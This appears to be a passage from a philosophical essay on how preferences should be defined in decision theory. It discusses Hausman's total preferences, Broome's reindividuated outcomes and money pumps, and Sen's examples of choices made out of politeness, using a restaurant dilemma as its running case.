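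Suppose Jack can have one scoop of ice cream or two. One evening, after a light meal, he takes two. Another evening, after a large dinner, he takes one. A small bribe would not have changed his mind either time, so he is not indifferent. By choice determination, he preferred two scoops to one on the first evening and one to two on the second. But under context independence, a preference between the same two things can't reverse with the size of the dinner, and under stability, we can't say that Jack's preferences simply changed. To keep all the assumptions, we have to say that he had different options on the two evenings, namely one or two scoops after a light meal on the first and one or two scoops after a large dinner on the second.

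Jack's choice also depends on whether his stomach is upset, whether he is on a diet and whether two scoops are likely to drip on his elegant suit. Hausman concludes that Jack ranks complete states of the world, such as two that differ only in how many scoops he eats, and has no preference between one scoop and two as such.

The argument gives us a reason to add a detail to the description only if that detail could change Jack's choice, and the number of moons around Jupiter presumably could not. So, strictly, it does not show that the description must be of a complete state. The American economist Kenneth Arrow likewise required only that a description include "everything that matters to the agent", which can be short if the agent cares about very little. Hausman quotes Arrow in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, and says that he himself has no preference between "a cup of coffee"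 and "a bottle of beer". Which he prefers depends on whether it is seven in the morning and he is eating cereal, or a hot afternoon and he has just mown the lawn.

The restaurant case shows why the argument needs both context independence and choice determination. The ranking of cuisines in table one is the same in every context but does not determine the choice. The cuisine ranking in table two determines the choice on any given night but varies with what the friends want. Only the ranking of whole evenings meets both conditions.

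Hausman thinks social scientists face a similar choice, because experiments show that people's preferences are volatile. They can treat preferences as total and accept that they vary with context, or treat them as stable and accept that they are partial and compete with other influences on choice. Hausman favors treating them as total.

Choice determination sounds like a bold claim about people, since it seems to imply that nobody ever knowingly acts against their preferences. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman describes it as more of a modelling decision. If "preference" covers everything that influences choice apart from beliefs and constraints, only random errors can break the link. The polite diner is therefore no counterexample, because a total ranking already includes politeness. (The economist Amartya Sen, who thinks that people can act from commitment against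 their preferences, would not use the word this way.)

If treating preferences as total is a modelling decision, it has to be justified by its usefulness. Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, lists four reasons Hausman gives for it: economists already treat preferences as total, doing so separates what preferences are from what they depend on, it roughly fits everyday speech, and game theory needs it. Lehtinen gives most weight to the last. Game theorists work out what players will do from their payoffs, and if the payoffs leave out a motive, such as a dislike of letting friends down, the answer may be wrong. The appeal to everyday speech is weaker, because Hausman says everyday preferences are usually overall rather than total.

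Total evaluations still leave room for the diner's taste in food. *Taking Preferences Seriously* (Decancq 2013) explains that Hausman calls rankings of the alternatives themselves *final preferences* and rankings of their properties and consequences *distal preferences*. The diner has distal preferences for Italian food and for company. Given what the friends will do, these produce a final preference for the Mexican evening. Without distal preferences, an economist could explain the choice only by saying that the diner preferred what they chose. Decancq, an economist, worries that appealing to distal preferences only postpones the problem, since someone still has to explain where they come from.

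### Does anyone make such judgements?

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner rejects Hausman's account of preferences as judgements that one thing is better than another, all things considered. Angner denies that preferences in economics are such judgements or that economists should think of them that way, and argues that economists do not need an explicit definition of this kind. A chess player who knows how a bishop moves does not need to know what it is made of. Similarly, an economist who knows the axioms and how to apply them may not need to know whether someone's ranking is a judgement, a habit or a reflex.

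Angner also doubts that people form preferences in the way Hausman seemed to describe. Hausman had called a complete and transitive ranking a "remarkable intellectual achievement" that requires comparing alternatives exhaustively. Angner took this to commit economists to the psychological theory that people build their preferences from a great many partial evaluations. He argued that cognitive science, supported by evolutionary considerations, has more or less refuted that theory, and that practising economists do not use it to model how preferences form. A further difficulty is that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons, which presumably choose by rather different means from ours, as Thoma (2021) notes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*.

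Hausman replies that he never meant to say people have a complete and transitive ranking of all possible alternatives. Nobody does, so economists don't need a theory of how people arrive at one. The ranking is an idealization that works well enough when there are few options, as when someone buying a car has a short list. Hausman admits that some of his wording invited Angner's reading. In his restated definition, preferences are evaluations only in the sense that they are rankings that influence choice, and total only in the sense that every other influence on choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, works through them.

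This answers the psychological objection, but it weakens the link between preference and judgement. In Hausman's 2012 account, a comparative evaluation was a judgement that one thing is better than another. A ranking that influences choice need not be a judgement, and a pigeon could have such a ranking. Hausman now accepts the philosopher Francesco Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have preferences too, though the causes of those preferences differ from the causes in people.

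Hausman and Angner's remaining disagreement is mainly about whether economists gain anything from defining preference. Hausman thinks they do, because what many economists say about preferences conflicts with what they do. Some say that preferences are just choices, yet economists regularly need preferences between things that nobody gets to choose. For example, someone can prefer that no hurricane strikes Puerto Rico. The diner's favourite evening, Italian with friends, was not available either, but an economist would want it in the ranking to predict what the diner will do if the friends change their minds.

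### Coffee, tea and the level of detail

Johanna Thoma agrees with Hausman that decision theory needs detailed options, but draws a different conclusion. In Thoma's example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though the house has both each day. Her flatmate explains her choices by saying that she prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to keep her nerves down for an important meeting on the second day. If he models this with only two outcomes, "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", he has to treat her as indifferent. But he knows she isn't, because she would have made the same choices even if he had mislaid the drink she wanted. So he has to add the caffeine and the meeting to the outcomes. To cover other mornings, he may also need to add how much milk is left, whether she is late and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker.

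So far this is the same reasoning as with Jack's ice cream. But the flatmate originally cited a taste for coffee and a wish to be calm, not a preference between these bundles. Thoma calls such attitudes coarse-grained, because each is about a feature that many different mornings can share. The preferences in decision theory are fine-grained, since they are preferences between mornings described in enough detail to cover whatever might affect the choice. Thoma concludes that these fine-grained preferences are not the ones we normally cite to explain what people do.

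Fine-grained preferences don't explain much by themselves, either. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one card with a picture of a mythical creature for another. If we ask why and the child says "because I preferred it", we still don't know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or gave an advantage in a later game. Even a full description of the card wouldn't show whether the child chose it because of a given feature or in spite of it. Similarly, in the restaurant case, "the diner preferred the whole Mexican evening" is true both of someone who loves Mexican food and of someone who puts up with it.

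Thoma also doubts that people usually have fine-grained preferences in mind when they choose. On a tired morning, she thinks of coffee and makes some, without considering that she has no meeting and is not running late. She would not have made coffee if there had been a meeting, so her choices are consistent at that level of detail. But she may just have learned to think twice about coffee on important days. If she does weigh these details unconsciously, the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and adding a mental verdict in between would explain nothing more. She can still be choosing coffee for a reason, its taste, and doing what best serves her desires on balance.

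Thoma therefore treats the fine-grained preferences of decision theory as descriptions of what people choose or would choose. Everyday explanations can then draw on the coarse attitudes that we infer from those choices. (The modeller still has to describe the options in a way that fits what the chooser believes, a concession that Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, calls a limited mentalism.)

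Hausman objects that context independence is only an idealization, and that people who use decision theory don't have to describe options completely. To explain the two breakfasts, they only need to distinguish mornings when staying calm matters from mornings when it doesn't. The new options, such as tea before an important meeting, are still coarse, so some further detail could change Thoma's ranking of them, but this matters only if that detail comes up. Someone can easily have an attitude to tea before an important meeting, so decision theory could still be a tidier version of everyday explanation.

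Hausman adds that people's choices are no finer-grained than their attitudes. All Thoma chooses is coffee one day and tea the next. A theorist who had watched her for weeks would probably still be surprised if a sore throat led her to drink tea on a quiet day.

The appeal to idealization narrows the gap between everyday preferences and those of decision theory, but it does not quite deal with the tired coffee drinker, who didn't think about meetings at all. The point about choices is right about evidence, since an onlooker who sees a cup of tea does not see which details mattered. But a choice can settle a whole situation even if the chooser has an attitude to only part of it. Someone choosing coffee may think only of the taste, but if they drink it they also get the caffeine, the delay and the last of the milk.

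### What the diner prefers

None of these philosophers has to say that the diner prefers Mexican food. For Hausman, the diner prefers the Mexican evening with friends to the Italian evening alone. The diner has no preference, in the economist's sense, between Italian and Mexican food as such, just as Jack has none between one scoop and two. Hausman often writes of a preference for beer as shorthand for a preference for a complete state of the world in which he drinks one. In the restaurant case that shorthand is misleading, because "the diner prefers Mexican" sounds like a remark about food even when it is meant as a remark about the entire evening.

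On Thoma's view, "I prefer Italian" is true in its ordinary sense, because it reports a coarse-grained attitude, which friendship outweighed on this occasion. The diner also prefers the Mexican evening in the decision theorist's sense, which describes only what they chose or would choose. On Angner's view, an economist can use whatever ranking makes the model work, without first defining what kind of thing a preference is.

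Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "preference". Everyone can agree that the diner likes Italian food better, went to the Mexican restaurant, and would have gone to the Italian one if the friends had been willing. If the commenter had said "I like the food better" and Psy-Kosh had said "you rank the evening higher, everything considered", they would have had little to argue about.

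Hausman and Thoma agree on much of what explains a person's choices. Thoma values coarse attitudes because a taste for coffee helps explain what someone chooses on many different mornings. Hausman says that a person's past votes between two candidates help predict a vote between two others only if they show what the voter thinks of the new candidates' policies and personalities. Both would want to know the diner's taste in food to predict what the diner will order alone next week, whether or not they call that taste a preference.

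Hausman and Thoma also disagree about what goes on in the diner's mind, and a change of wording would not remove that disagreement. Suppose the diner follows the friends into the Mexican restaurant in the middle of a conversation and never considers going anywhere else. On Hausman's restated definition, the diner can still have a total preference for this evening, because a ranking can influence a choice without the diner having thought about it. On Thoma's account, a fondness for the friends or a habit of staying with the group could have led to the choice, without any attitude to the evening as a whole. Asking the diner on the way home might not settle the question. Thoma cites evidence that people typically construct detailed preferences on the spot when asked for them, so "yes, I preferred this" could be a verdict the diner has only just reached.

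## If every option is described in full, does choice still reveal anything?

Psy-Kosh's total states include everything the chooser cares about, and some people care about what they turned down. Eating Italian food alone after walking out on your friends is worse than eating it alone when they are all ill, because in the first case you could have joined them. A full description of an evening may therefore have to mention the other evenings on the menu. But if every description mentions the menu, no option appears on two menus, so nobody can violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

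### Why tagged options never conflict

If each option is tagged with the menu it comes from, option x on menu S becomes (x, S). When S and T are different menus, (x, S) and (x, T) are different options. Different menus then have no options in common, so no pattern of choices can violate the weak axiom.

It also follows that some complete and transitive ranking fits whatever the person chooses. One such ranking assigns 1 to every chosen option and 0 to every rejected one. Each fully described option appears on only one menu, so no option is both chosen and rejected, and on every menu the chosen options rank above the rejected ones.

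A small case shows how much information the tags remove. Suppose someone chooses between a and b, then b and c, then a and c. There are eight possible sets of choices. Without tags, six of them fit exactly one strict ordering of a, b and c, and the other two are circular and fit none. An observer therefore either learns the whole ranking or finds that the choices are inconsistent.

If each option is tagged with its menu, there are six options, because a, b and c each appear on two menus. Six options make 15 pairs, and the choices settle three of them. Transitivity can't extend these results to other pairs, because the three settled pairs have no option in common. The six options have 720 strict orderings, and each choice rules out half of those that remain, which leaves 90. This is true for all eight patterns of choice, including the circular ones. In larger cases, choice settles a smaller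 share of the comparisons. Ten options offered in pairs give 90 tagged options and 4,005 comparisons, of which choice settles 45.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reaches the same difficulty from an everyday choice in *Objects of revealed preference*. You can have an apple or a banana, and you take the apple. Perhaps you prefer apples, but you may have wanted to leave the banana for Schwarz, or you may like to take whatever is on the left. You might even care that it is a Monday afternoon in Paris and that these were the two fruits on offer. If we don't want to decide in advance what people care about, we have to include all of this in the description of each option, and then you will never face the same option twice. Schwarz concludes that the method of inferring preferences from choices breaks down completely.

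The choice still reveals that you ranked this apple, here and now, above this banana. But that only restates the choice and doesn't help predict what you will take on Tuesday.

### Maurice's holiday

The British philosopher John Broome used the same difficulty to argue about rationality in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). His opponents follow David Hume in holding that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024) that standard decision theory is a formal version of the moderate view.

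Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks that staying at home would then be cowardly. (Turning down the mountains for Rome seems to him cultured, not cowardly.) With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are circular:

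H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

Maurice has a reason for each preference, and he doesn't seem irrational. To make him consistent, we can split "home" in two. Let Hᵣ be staying at home when he could have gone to Rome, and Hₘ staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. His ranking is then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

which is transitive. Amartya Sen's examples of guests who choose fruit politely have the same structure.

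Although this splits only one of the three options, transitivity can no longer rule out any of Maurice's choices. He now chooses between Hᵣ and R, between R and M, and between M and Hₘ. Because Hᵣ and Hₘ are different options, he could reverse any or all of these choices without creating a cycle.

People with much worse reasons than Maurice's can split their options in the same way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a higher return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. He can split Fiat into Fiat-when-Renault-is-the-alternative and Fiat-when-Volkswagen-is-the-alternative, which makes his preferences as transitive as Maurice's. Broome argues that transitivity is an empty requirement unless something limits such splitting.

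Transitivity still requires that if Maurice prefers Hᵣ to R and R to M, he prefers Hᵣ to M. He must also prefer R to Hₘ, and Hᵣ to Hₘ. But he can never choose between Hᵣ and M, because if mountaineering is available, the home he can choose is Hₘ. Broome calls preferences that a choice could express *practical*. Transitivity constrains none of Maurice's three practical preferences, only preferences that no choice could express. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes Broome's conclusion that even a moderate Humean must accept "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever".

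This is awkward for Psy-Kosh's definition, which covers what you would choose as well as what you have chosen. Hypothetical choices usually add a lot of evidence, since we can ask what the diner would do if the friends changed their minds. But Hᵣ and M can't both be options in the same choice, even a hypothetical one. If preferring means being disposed to choose, Maurice has no preference between them, so his ranking is incomplete.

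### Which differences count?

Broome offers two remedies. The first is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets Maurice draw any distinctions he likes, but requires him to be indifferent between two outcomes if nothing about them justifies a preference.

Suppose Maurice has no good reason to care which option he turned down to stay at home. Under the first remedy, Hᵣ and Hₘ are then the same outcome, so his preferences are circular again. Under the second, he must be indifferent between them, but transitivity also requires him to prefer Hᵣ to Hₘ, so he is inconsistent. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, and cowardice makes staying at home worse, he is consistent under either remedy. Broome treats the two remedies as essentially the same condition.

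A Humean can't accept either, because both imply that some preferences are irrational however well they fit with the person's other preferences, and Humeans deny this. Broome therefore argues that a Humean has to become extreme or give up the view.

Filipović doubts that anyone can say which differences justify a preference. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to split "home" into two options, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen is not. If it isn't good enough, Maurice may ask why he should ignore a feeling that will spoil his weekend.

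Broome's remedies also require an observer to already know which differences are worth caring about. This is a judgement about value that no record of choices contains.

### Preferences that no choice could express

In a 1996 article, James Dreier tried to save the moderate view by taking the impractical preferences seriously. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when Rome was the alternative", but he can imagine both and ask himself which he would like more. If he prefers staying at home when doing so isn't cowardly, his ranking is transitive. If he doesn't, or if he never noticed that his preferences went round in a circle, he is irrational. Transitivity then has consequences again, because someone could violate it.

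Mamou objects by describing two more travellers. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses staying at home over Rome, because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she presumably fails Dreier's test, because she would rather ski than stay at home and so doesn't prefer Hᵣ to M.

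Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she happens to prefer Hᵣ to M because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes the test, but her choices make sense because of how she feels about Rome when she could be at home, not because of the preference the test asks about. Mamou concludes that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for being rational.

Dreier has a fairly good reply to the first case. For Mauricette, Rome is the option to split. Let Rₘ be Rome when the alternative was mountaineering (M), and Rₕ be Rome when the alternative was staying at home (H). Her ranking is Rₘ ≻ M ≻ H ≻ Rₕ, and the matching question is whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. She probably would, since she loves the city. Mamou anticipates this kind of amendment and answers that people would then have to check every comparison of this sort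 before they could call themselves rational. With all three options split, as in the count above, no choice could settle 12 of the 15 comparisons.

Herb is a more serious problem for Dreier. Filipović points out that Herb might sincerely report all the imaginary preferences that transitivity requires. He likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well rank that version of Fiat above Volkswagen. These extra preferences make his ranking complete, but they don't make his investments any more sensible.

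Dreier's proposal gives transitivity something to rule out, but it raises a further problem for defining preference by choice. The evidence now has to come from what Maurice reports about his imagination, whereas Samuelson wanted a theory that needed no introspection.

### Properties that can recur

Philip Pettit argued in 1991 that decision theory describes the wrong things. It records people's attitudes to prospects, such as going to the cinema tonight, but people want a prospect because of its properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema but knows that this would disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. One property of the prospect attracts him and another repels him. Pettit concluded that decision theory can't stand alone because it needs a rule for when two outcomes are the same, and that this rule should come from the properties people mention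 when they explain their choices to each other.

Mamou finds this last step unconvincing, because Pettit gives no explicit argument that the rule must come from everyday psychology. Even so, properties help with the problem of evidence, because the same property can occur on many menus. (The reason-based theory of Dietrich and List (2009), in which an agent's motivating reasons determine their preferences, is similar in spirit.)

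Suppose Maurice has just carried a neighbour out of a burning house, so nobody, including Maurice himself, could now think him a coward for staying at home. If cowardice was all that made Hₘ worse than Hᵣ, he should now stay at home when someone invites him mountaineering. If he goes anyway, cowardice was not the whole explanation. This is a real choice, and it tests nearly the same preference that Dreier asked Maurice to imagine. The test is possible only because we described staying at home by a property, cowardice, that can be absent even when mountaineering is available.

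Herb's original reason can't be tested this way. The property he cares about is being on offer next to Volkswagen, and nobody can offer him Fiat next to Volkswagen without it. Filipović thinks Herb could get around a ban on properties that merely mention the alternatives. He could say that Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War, and that he thinks of this only when comparing the two. This is no better as a reason for buying Volkswagen, but it is more informative, because an observer who knows it can predict what Herb will do if someone offers him shares in Ferrari and BMW. So a way of describing options can make choices informative without making them reasonable, which may be enough for anyone who only wants to predict what people will do.

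### Leaving the description to someone else

Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory was never supposed to say how to describe options. It starts from a description and assumes that this includes everything the agent cares about, which Mamou calls the relevance claim. Maurice has two descriptions, one with three options and one with four, and he can't maintain that both include everything relevant. His preferences are circular and irrational if the description with three options is right, but not if the one with four is. Decision theory determines whether his preferences are rational under either description, so it isn't empty. Choosing between the descriptions requires a separate theory, which nobody has yet worked out.

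The usual interpretation of a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), which Mamou discusses, relies on the same assumption. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. The two questions describe the same results, and theorists usually call the answers inconsistent. This requires assuming that people care only about how many live and die, and that being "saved" and not dying are the same outcome.

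Mamou concludes that Richard Jeffrey's theory does not help settle whether Maurice is rational. In that theory, the value of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true, so "home" has a single value somewhere between those of its two versions. Suppose Hᵣ is worth 4, R 3, M 2 and Hₘ 1, and that if Maurice stays at home, the two versions are equally likely. Home as such is then worth 2.5, less than Rome and more than mountaineering. But Maurice never chooses home as such. When the alternative is Rome, he knows that staying at home will not be cowardly, so he compares 4 with 3 and stays.

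The division of labour protects decision theory from the charge that it is empty, but only by moving the problem to the other theory. Filipović replies that if that theory allows whatever the agent cares about, Herb will say that he cares about what is next to Fiat. If it doesn't, it must rely on the kind of judgement about reasons that Humeans reject.

The usual argument for having transitive preferences is that people with circular preferences can be made to lose money, as the stamp collector was. This argument also faces a difficulty, because people with transitive preferences can lose money in the same way. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay at home. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time to go. He has paid three times to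 end up with the trip he started with, although his ranking of the four options is transitive.

Broome replies that this is like stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. The dealer's offer turned Hᵣ into Hₘ, which is worse, before Maurice had agreed to anything. This is a reasonable defence of Maurice, but it also means that the threat of losing money can't justify transitivity between fully described options, since Maurice's preferences are transitive and he loses money anyway. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, presents this as a dilemma for Mamou's solution, in which one must either accept Broome's conclusions or lose money-pump arguments as an effective defence of the axioms. The dilemma also applies to Psy-Kosh, who relied on the same kind of argument.

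### Preferring only bundles of goods

In practice, economists avoid this problem by limiting what people can have preferences about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they commonly treat the things people rank as bundles of goods, written as lists of quantities. If the goods are tacos and slices of pizza, (2, 4) means two tacos and four slices, regardless of who is at the table or what else was for sale. The same bundle can be affordable in many weeks, so a shopper's choices in different weeks can contradict each other.

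Suppose that in the first week tacos cost $1 and slices $2. The shopper buys 2 tacos and 4 slices for $10, when they could have bought 6 tacos and 1 slice for $8. In the second week tacos cost $2 and slices $1. The shopper buys 6 tacos and 1 slice for $13, when they could have bought 2 tacos and 4 slices for $8. Each week they passed over a cheaper bundle that they bought in the other week, which violates the weak axiom.

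But perhaps some friends who love tacos came round in the second week. The shopper's behaviour then makes sense, and it looks inconsistent only because the description leaves out the guests. Schwarz complains that economists' utility functions often misrepresent what people value because they omit such facts. Leaving out company may be harmless if company rarely affects what people buy, but a description that omits it can't be used to find out whether it does. Schwarz does not know of a good solution.

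Filipović would describe options in more detail than bundles allow, but not in full. Options are things a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Their descriptions can include how the person got them, so $100 from a theft differs from $100 as a gift, but cannot include what the person turned down. Filipović accepts that this makes Maurice's preferences circular, and gives up the claim that rational preferences must always be transitive. Maurice could still avoid the dealer by taking the first acceptable holiday and ignoring later offers.

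This rule can handle most of the restaurant case. "Mexican food with friends who wanted Mexican" describes an evening that could happen whether or not an Italian restaurant was open. It can therefore appear on many menus, and the diner's choices from those menus can be consistent or inconsistent with each other. "Italian food after walking out on the friends" can appear only on menus that also include joining them. The rule therefore works for a diner who minds eating alone, but a diner who minds having refused company raises the same problem as Maurice.

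### A circle that disappears in the full description

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) start with a transitive ranking of full descriptions and show that it can look circular to someone who sees only part of each description. They study decisions where it matters what would have happened otherwise. For example, a doctor might think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let a patient die whom the drug would have saved. Critics had objected that such values lead to intransitive choices.

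In one of their examples there are three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 |

Someone choosing between two lotteries wants only to get a higher prize than the other lottery would have given. If the draws are independent, a beats b in five of the nine possible combinations, because a's 2 and 4 each beat only b's 1, and a's 9 beats all three of b's prizes. b also beats c in five of nine combinations, and c beats a in five of nine. So this person chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, although the average prize is 5 in every lottery.

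A full description includes both the lottery the person took and the alternative. There are six such descriptions. The three chosen ones tie at the top, each with a 5/9 chance of winning, and the three rejected ones tie at the bottom with 4/9. This ranking is complete and transitive. The preferences become circular only when we leave out the alternative and rank a, b and c by themselves. Koch and colleagues call this step a projection onto realized outcomes.

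They also work out when this kind of projection is safe. Suppose the value of taking one of two lotteries depends on both prizes, and that it makes no difference which lottery we list first. Then the projected choices are transitive for all lotteries, however the draws are related, only if the value has the form

u(prize received) + h(both prizes),

where h stays the same if the two prizes trade places. Whichever lottery the person takes, h adds the same amount, so it never affects the choice. In other words, we can be sure of avoiding circles only if what the person turned down makes no difference to what they choose.

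A second projection evaluates each lottery against a fixed, wider set, including lotteries that are not currently available. The resulting ranking is always transitive, so it avoids circles, but the order of two lotteries can depend on a third that nobody can choose. In one example, a ranks above b if the third lottery has a three-in-four chance of paying nothing, and below b if that chance is one in four.

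These results show that people who care about what might have been need not have incoherent preferences. But transitivity over full descriptions is easy to achieve. The ranking of the six descriptions puts chosen options on one level and rejected ones on another, like the 1s and 0s in the proof, and any set of choices can be ranked this way.

The lottery player's choices are informative because of the simple rule behind them. If we offer the player a choice between a certain prize of 5 and lottery a, the rule predicts that the player will take the 5, because a pays only 2 or 4 two times in three. If the choice is between the 5 and lottery b, the rule predicts that the player will take b, because b pays more than 5 two times in three. If the player does the opposite in either case, the rule is wrong. A ranking fitted only to the six tagged options could not have predicted either choice, because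 none of the earlier menus included a certain 5.

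## How should a choice made out of politeness be described?

The lottery player's choices look circular to anyone who doesn't know the rule behind them. Good manners can have the same effect. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a guest who finds one apple left in the fruit basket. She would like it, but decides to behave decently and takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking a particular apple and z taking the other one. Her choices are then

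c({x, y}) = {x} and c({x, y, z}) = {y}.

These choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she takes nothing when she could have the apple, then takes the apple when she could have nothing. They also break the strong axiom, which extends the same rule to chains of choices, and a condition that economists call α. Under α, if you would choose something from a large menu, you would also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. Someone who picks the apple from an apple, a pear and an orange should still pick it when the orange has gone. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, calls α the weakest of the classical conditions, and finds it hard to resist as a standard of rationality. (If the two apples are just alike, she would be content with either, and the second value should be {y, z}. That breaks α too.)

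Some rules of politeness violate α repeatedly. Baccelli, extending another of Sen's cases, imagines a greedy but courteous guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest takes the smaller of two slices, but if a bigger slice is added, the guest takes the one they have just refused. Each further slice that is bigger than all the others produces another violation.

Politeness can also make choices circular. In an example of Philip Pettit's, a diner chooses between two pieces of fruit and a companion gets the other. The diner takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the large one so that the companion can have the large one. If the diner could choose from all three fruits, any choice would violate α, because the diner rejects each fruit in one of the pairs.

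We can remove this circle by saying what the companion gets. Write (small, large) for the evening on which the diner eats the small apple and the companion the large one. The three choices are then

(large, orange) ≻ (orange, large), 
(orange, small) ≻ (small, orange), 
(small, large) ≻ (large, small).

These are six different outcomes, and the menu is not part of any of them. For example, a waiter could offer (small, large) alongside (orange, large), so further choices could still show that the diner is inconsistent.

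The same method works for the last apple if the guest wants someone else to have it. But if nobody else wants the apple and the host will throw it away, a guest who still leaves it cares about not being the person who took the last one. A list of who ate what doesn't show who took the last apple.

Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The guest's two choices, taking nothing and then taking an apple, fit together if we know about her manners, but we can't tell whether they do from the choices alone. Sen (2012) answers yes to the question in his title, *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, but accepts that there are still practical reasons to use conditions like the weak axiom.

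### What you get and how you get it

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) argues that people may care about the act of choosing as well as its result. A *culmination outcome* is what you end up with, such as an apple or a seat. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how you came to have it. Sen's example is a garden party with one especially comfortable chair. You would be delighted if the host made you sit in it, but you won't hurry over and take it yourself. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, but the comprehensive outcome differs because it includes whether you chose the chair yourself.

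Sen therefore lets the ranking of x against y vary with the situation. The ranking is *menu-dependent* if it depends on what else is on offer, as with the apples, and *chooser-dependent* if it depends on who chooses, as with the chair. The last apple may involve both, since a guest who would never take it herself might happily eat it if the host put it on her plate.

Chooser dependence is easier to test. We can't offer someone the last apple from a basket that has two, but we can keep the basket the same and change who picks. Who picks may also matter in the restaurant case. Suppose the friends want Mexican but agree to toss a coin, and the result is Italian. A considerate diner may enjoy that evening much more than one where they had persuaded everyone to have Italian, even if the food, the company and the friends' unmet wishes were the same. If so, a description of the total state has to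 include who decided, as well as the cuisine, the company and what the friends wanted.

### Three descriptions of the same good manners

There are at least three ways to describe what the rule against taking the last apple does to the guest's choice.

| What the rule does | How she ranks her options |
|---|---|
| Changes the outcome | One of several apples ≻ nothing ≻ the last apple |
| Changes the ranking | With two apples, apple ≻ nothing; with one apple, nothing ≻ apple |
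| Limits the menu | Apple ≻ nothing, however many there are |

A guest's polite rule against taking the last apple can be described in three ways. If the rule changes the outcome, taking the last apple is a different and worse thing than taking one of two. If it changes her ranking, the apple is the same option in both cases, but she rates it differently. If it limits her menu, she always prefers the apple but does not treat the last one as hers to take. Sen calls this a self-imposed constraint. The guest first sets aside the options she won't allow herself, then picks the best of what remains.

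All three descriptions fit the two choices we have seen, and more choices of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Any constraint can be written as a ranking that puts the forbidden options at the bottom, and Sen discusses such "as if" preferences. We could distinguish the descriptions by what the guest does when the rule no longer applies. For example, Baccelli points out that once the host has eaten, the guest may be able to take the last apple without being rude.

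If the rule only limited her menu, she takes the last apple once everyone has eaten, because she preferred it all along. If the rule changed the outcome, we need to know more, because taking the last apple after everyone has eaten is a new option that the table doesn't rank. If rudeness was all that made the last apple worse, the new option is as good as one of several apples, and she takes it. If the rule changed her ranking, and the ranking depends only on the menu, she still leaves the apple, since the menu is still one apple or nothing. This description may suit a guest whose upbringing has left her with a distaste for last apples, whether or not anyone would mind. To predict anything else, we would have to let the ranking depend on the rule as well and say what it becomes without the rule.

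Another test is to vary the guest's hunger. Suppose taking nothing is worth 0, an apple is worth 3 and being rude is worth −5. Taking the last apple is then worth −2, so she leaves it. If she has missed lunch and an apple is worth 8, taking the last one is worth 3, so she takes it. A guest who follows a strict constraint leaves it however hungry she is. The test isn't conclusive, because her rule might be "leave the last apple unless you are starving", but it does show whether manners and appetite trade off against each other over the range of hunger we try.

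The choice of description affects Psy-Kosh's definition more than the original restaurant example did. The polite diner would enjoy the Italian evening more but goes along with the friends out of duty. The definition is right if letting the friends down makes the Italian evening the worse one, all things considered, or if the diner's ranking changes whenever the friends are waiting. But if duty only restricts which options the diner may choose, the diner prefers the whole Italian evening and gives it up anyway. The definition then gets the ranking of total states wrong, so replacing restaurants with total states doesn't help.

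We could find out whether a diner is acting from pleasure or duty if the friends texted that they have plenty of company and really don't mind who comes. The diner in table one, who goes for the pleasure of company, would still choose Mexican, by 7 points to 3. The diner who gave up the Italian restaurant only out of duty would now go there alone.

### Sympathy and commitment

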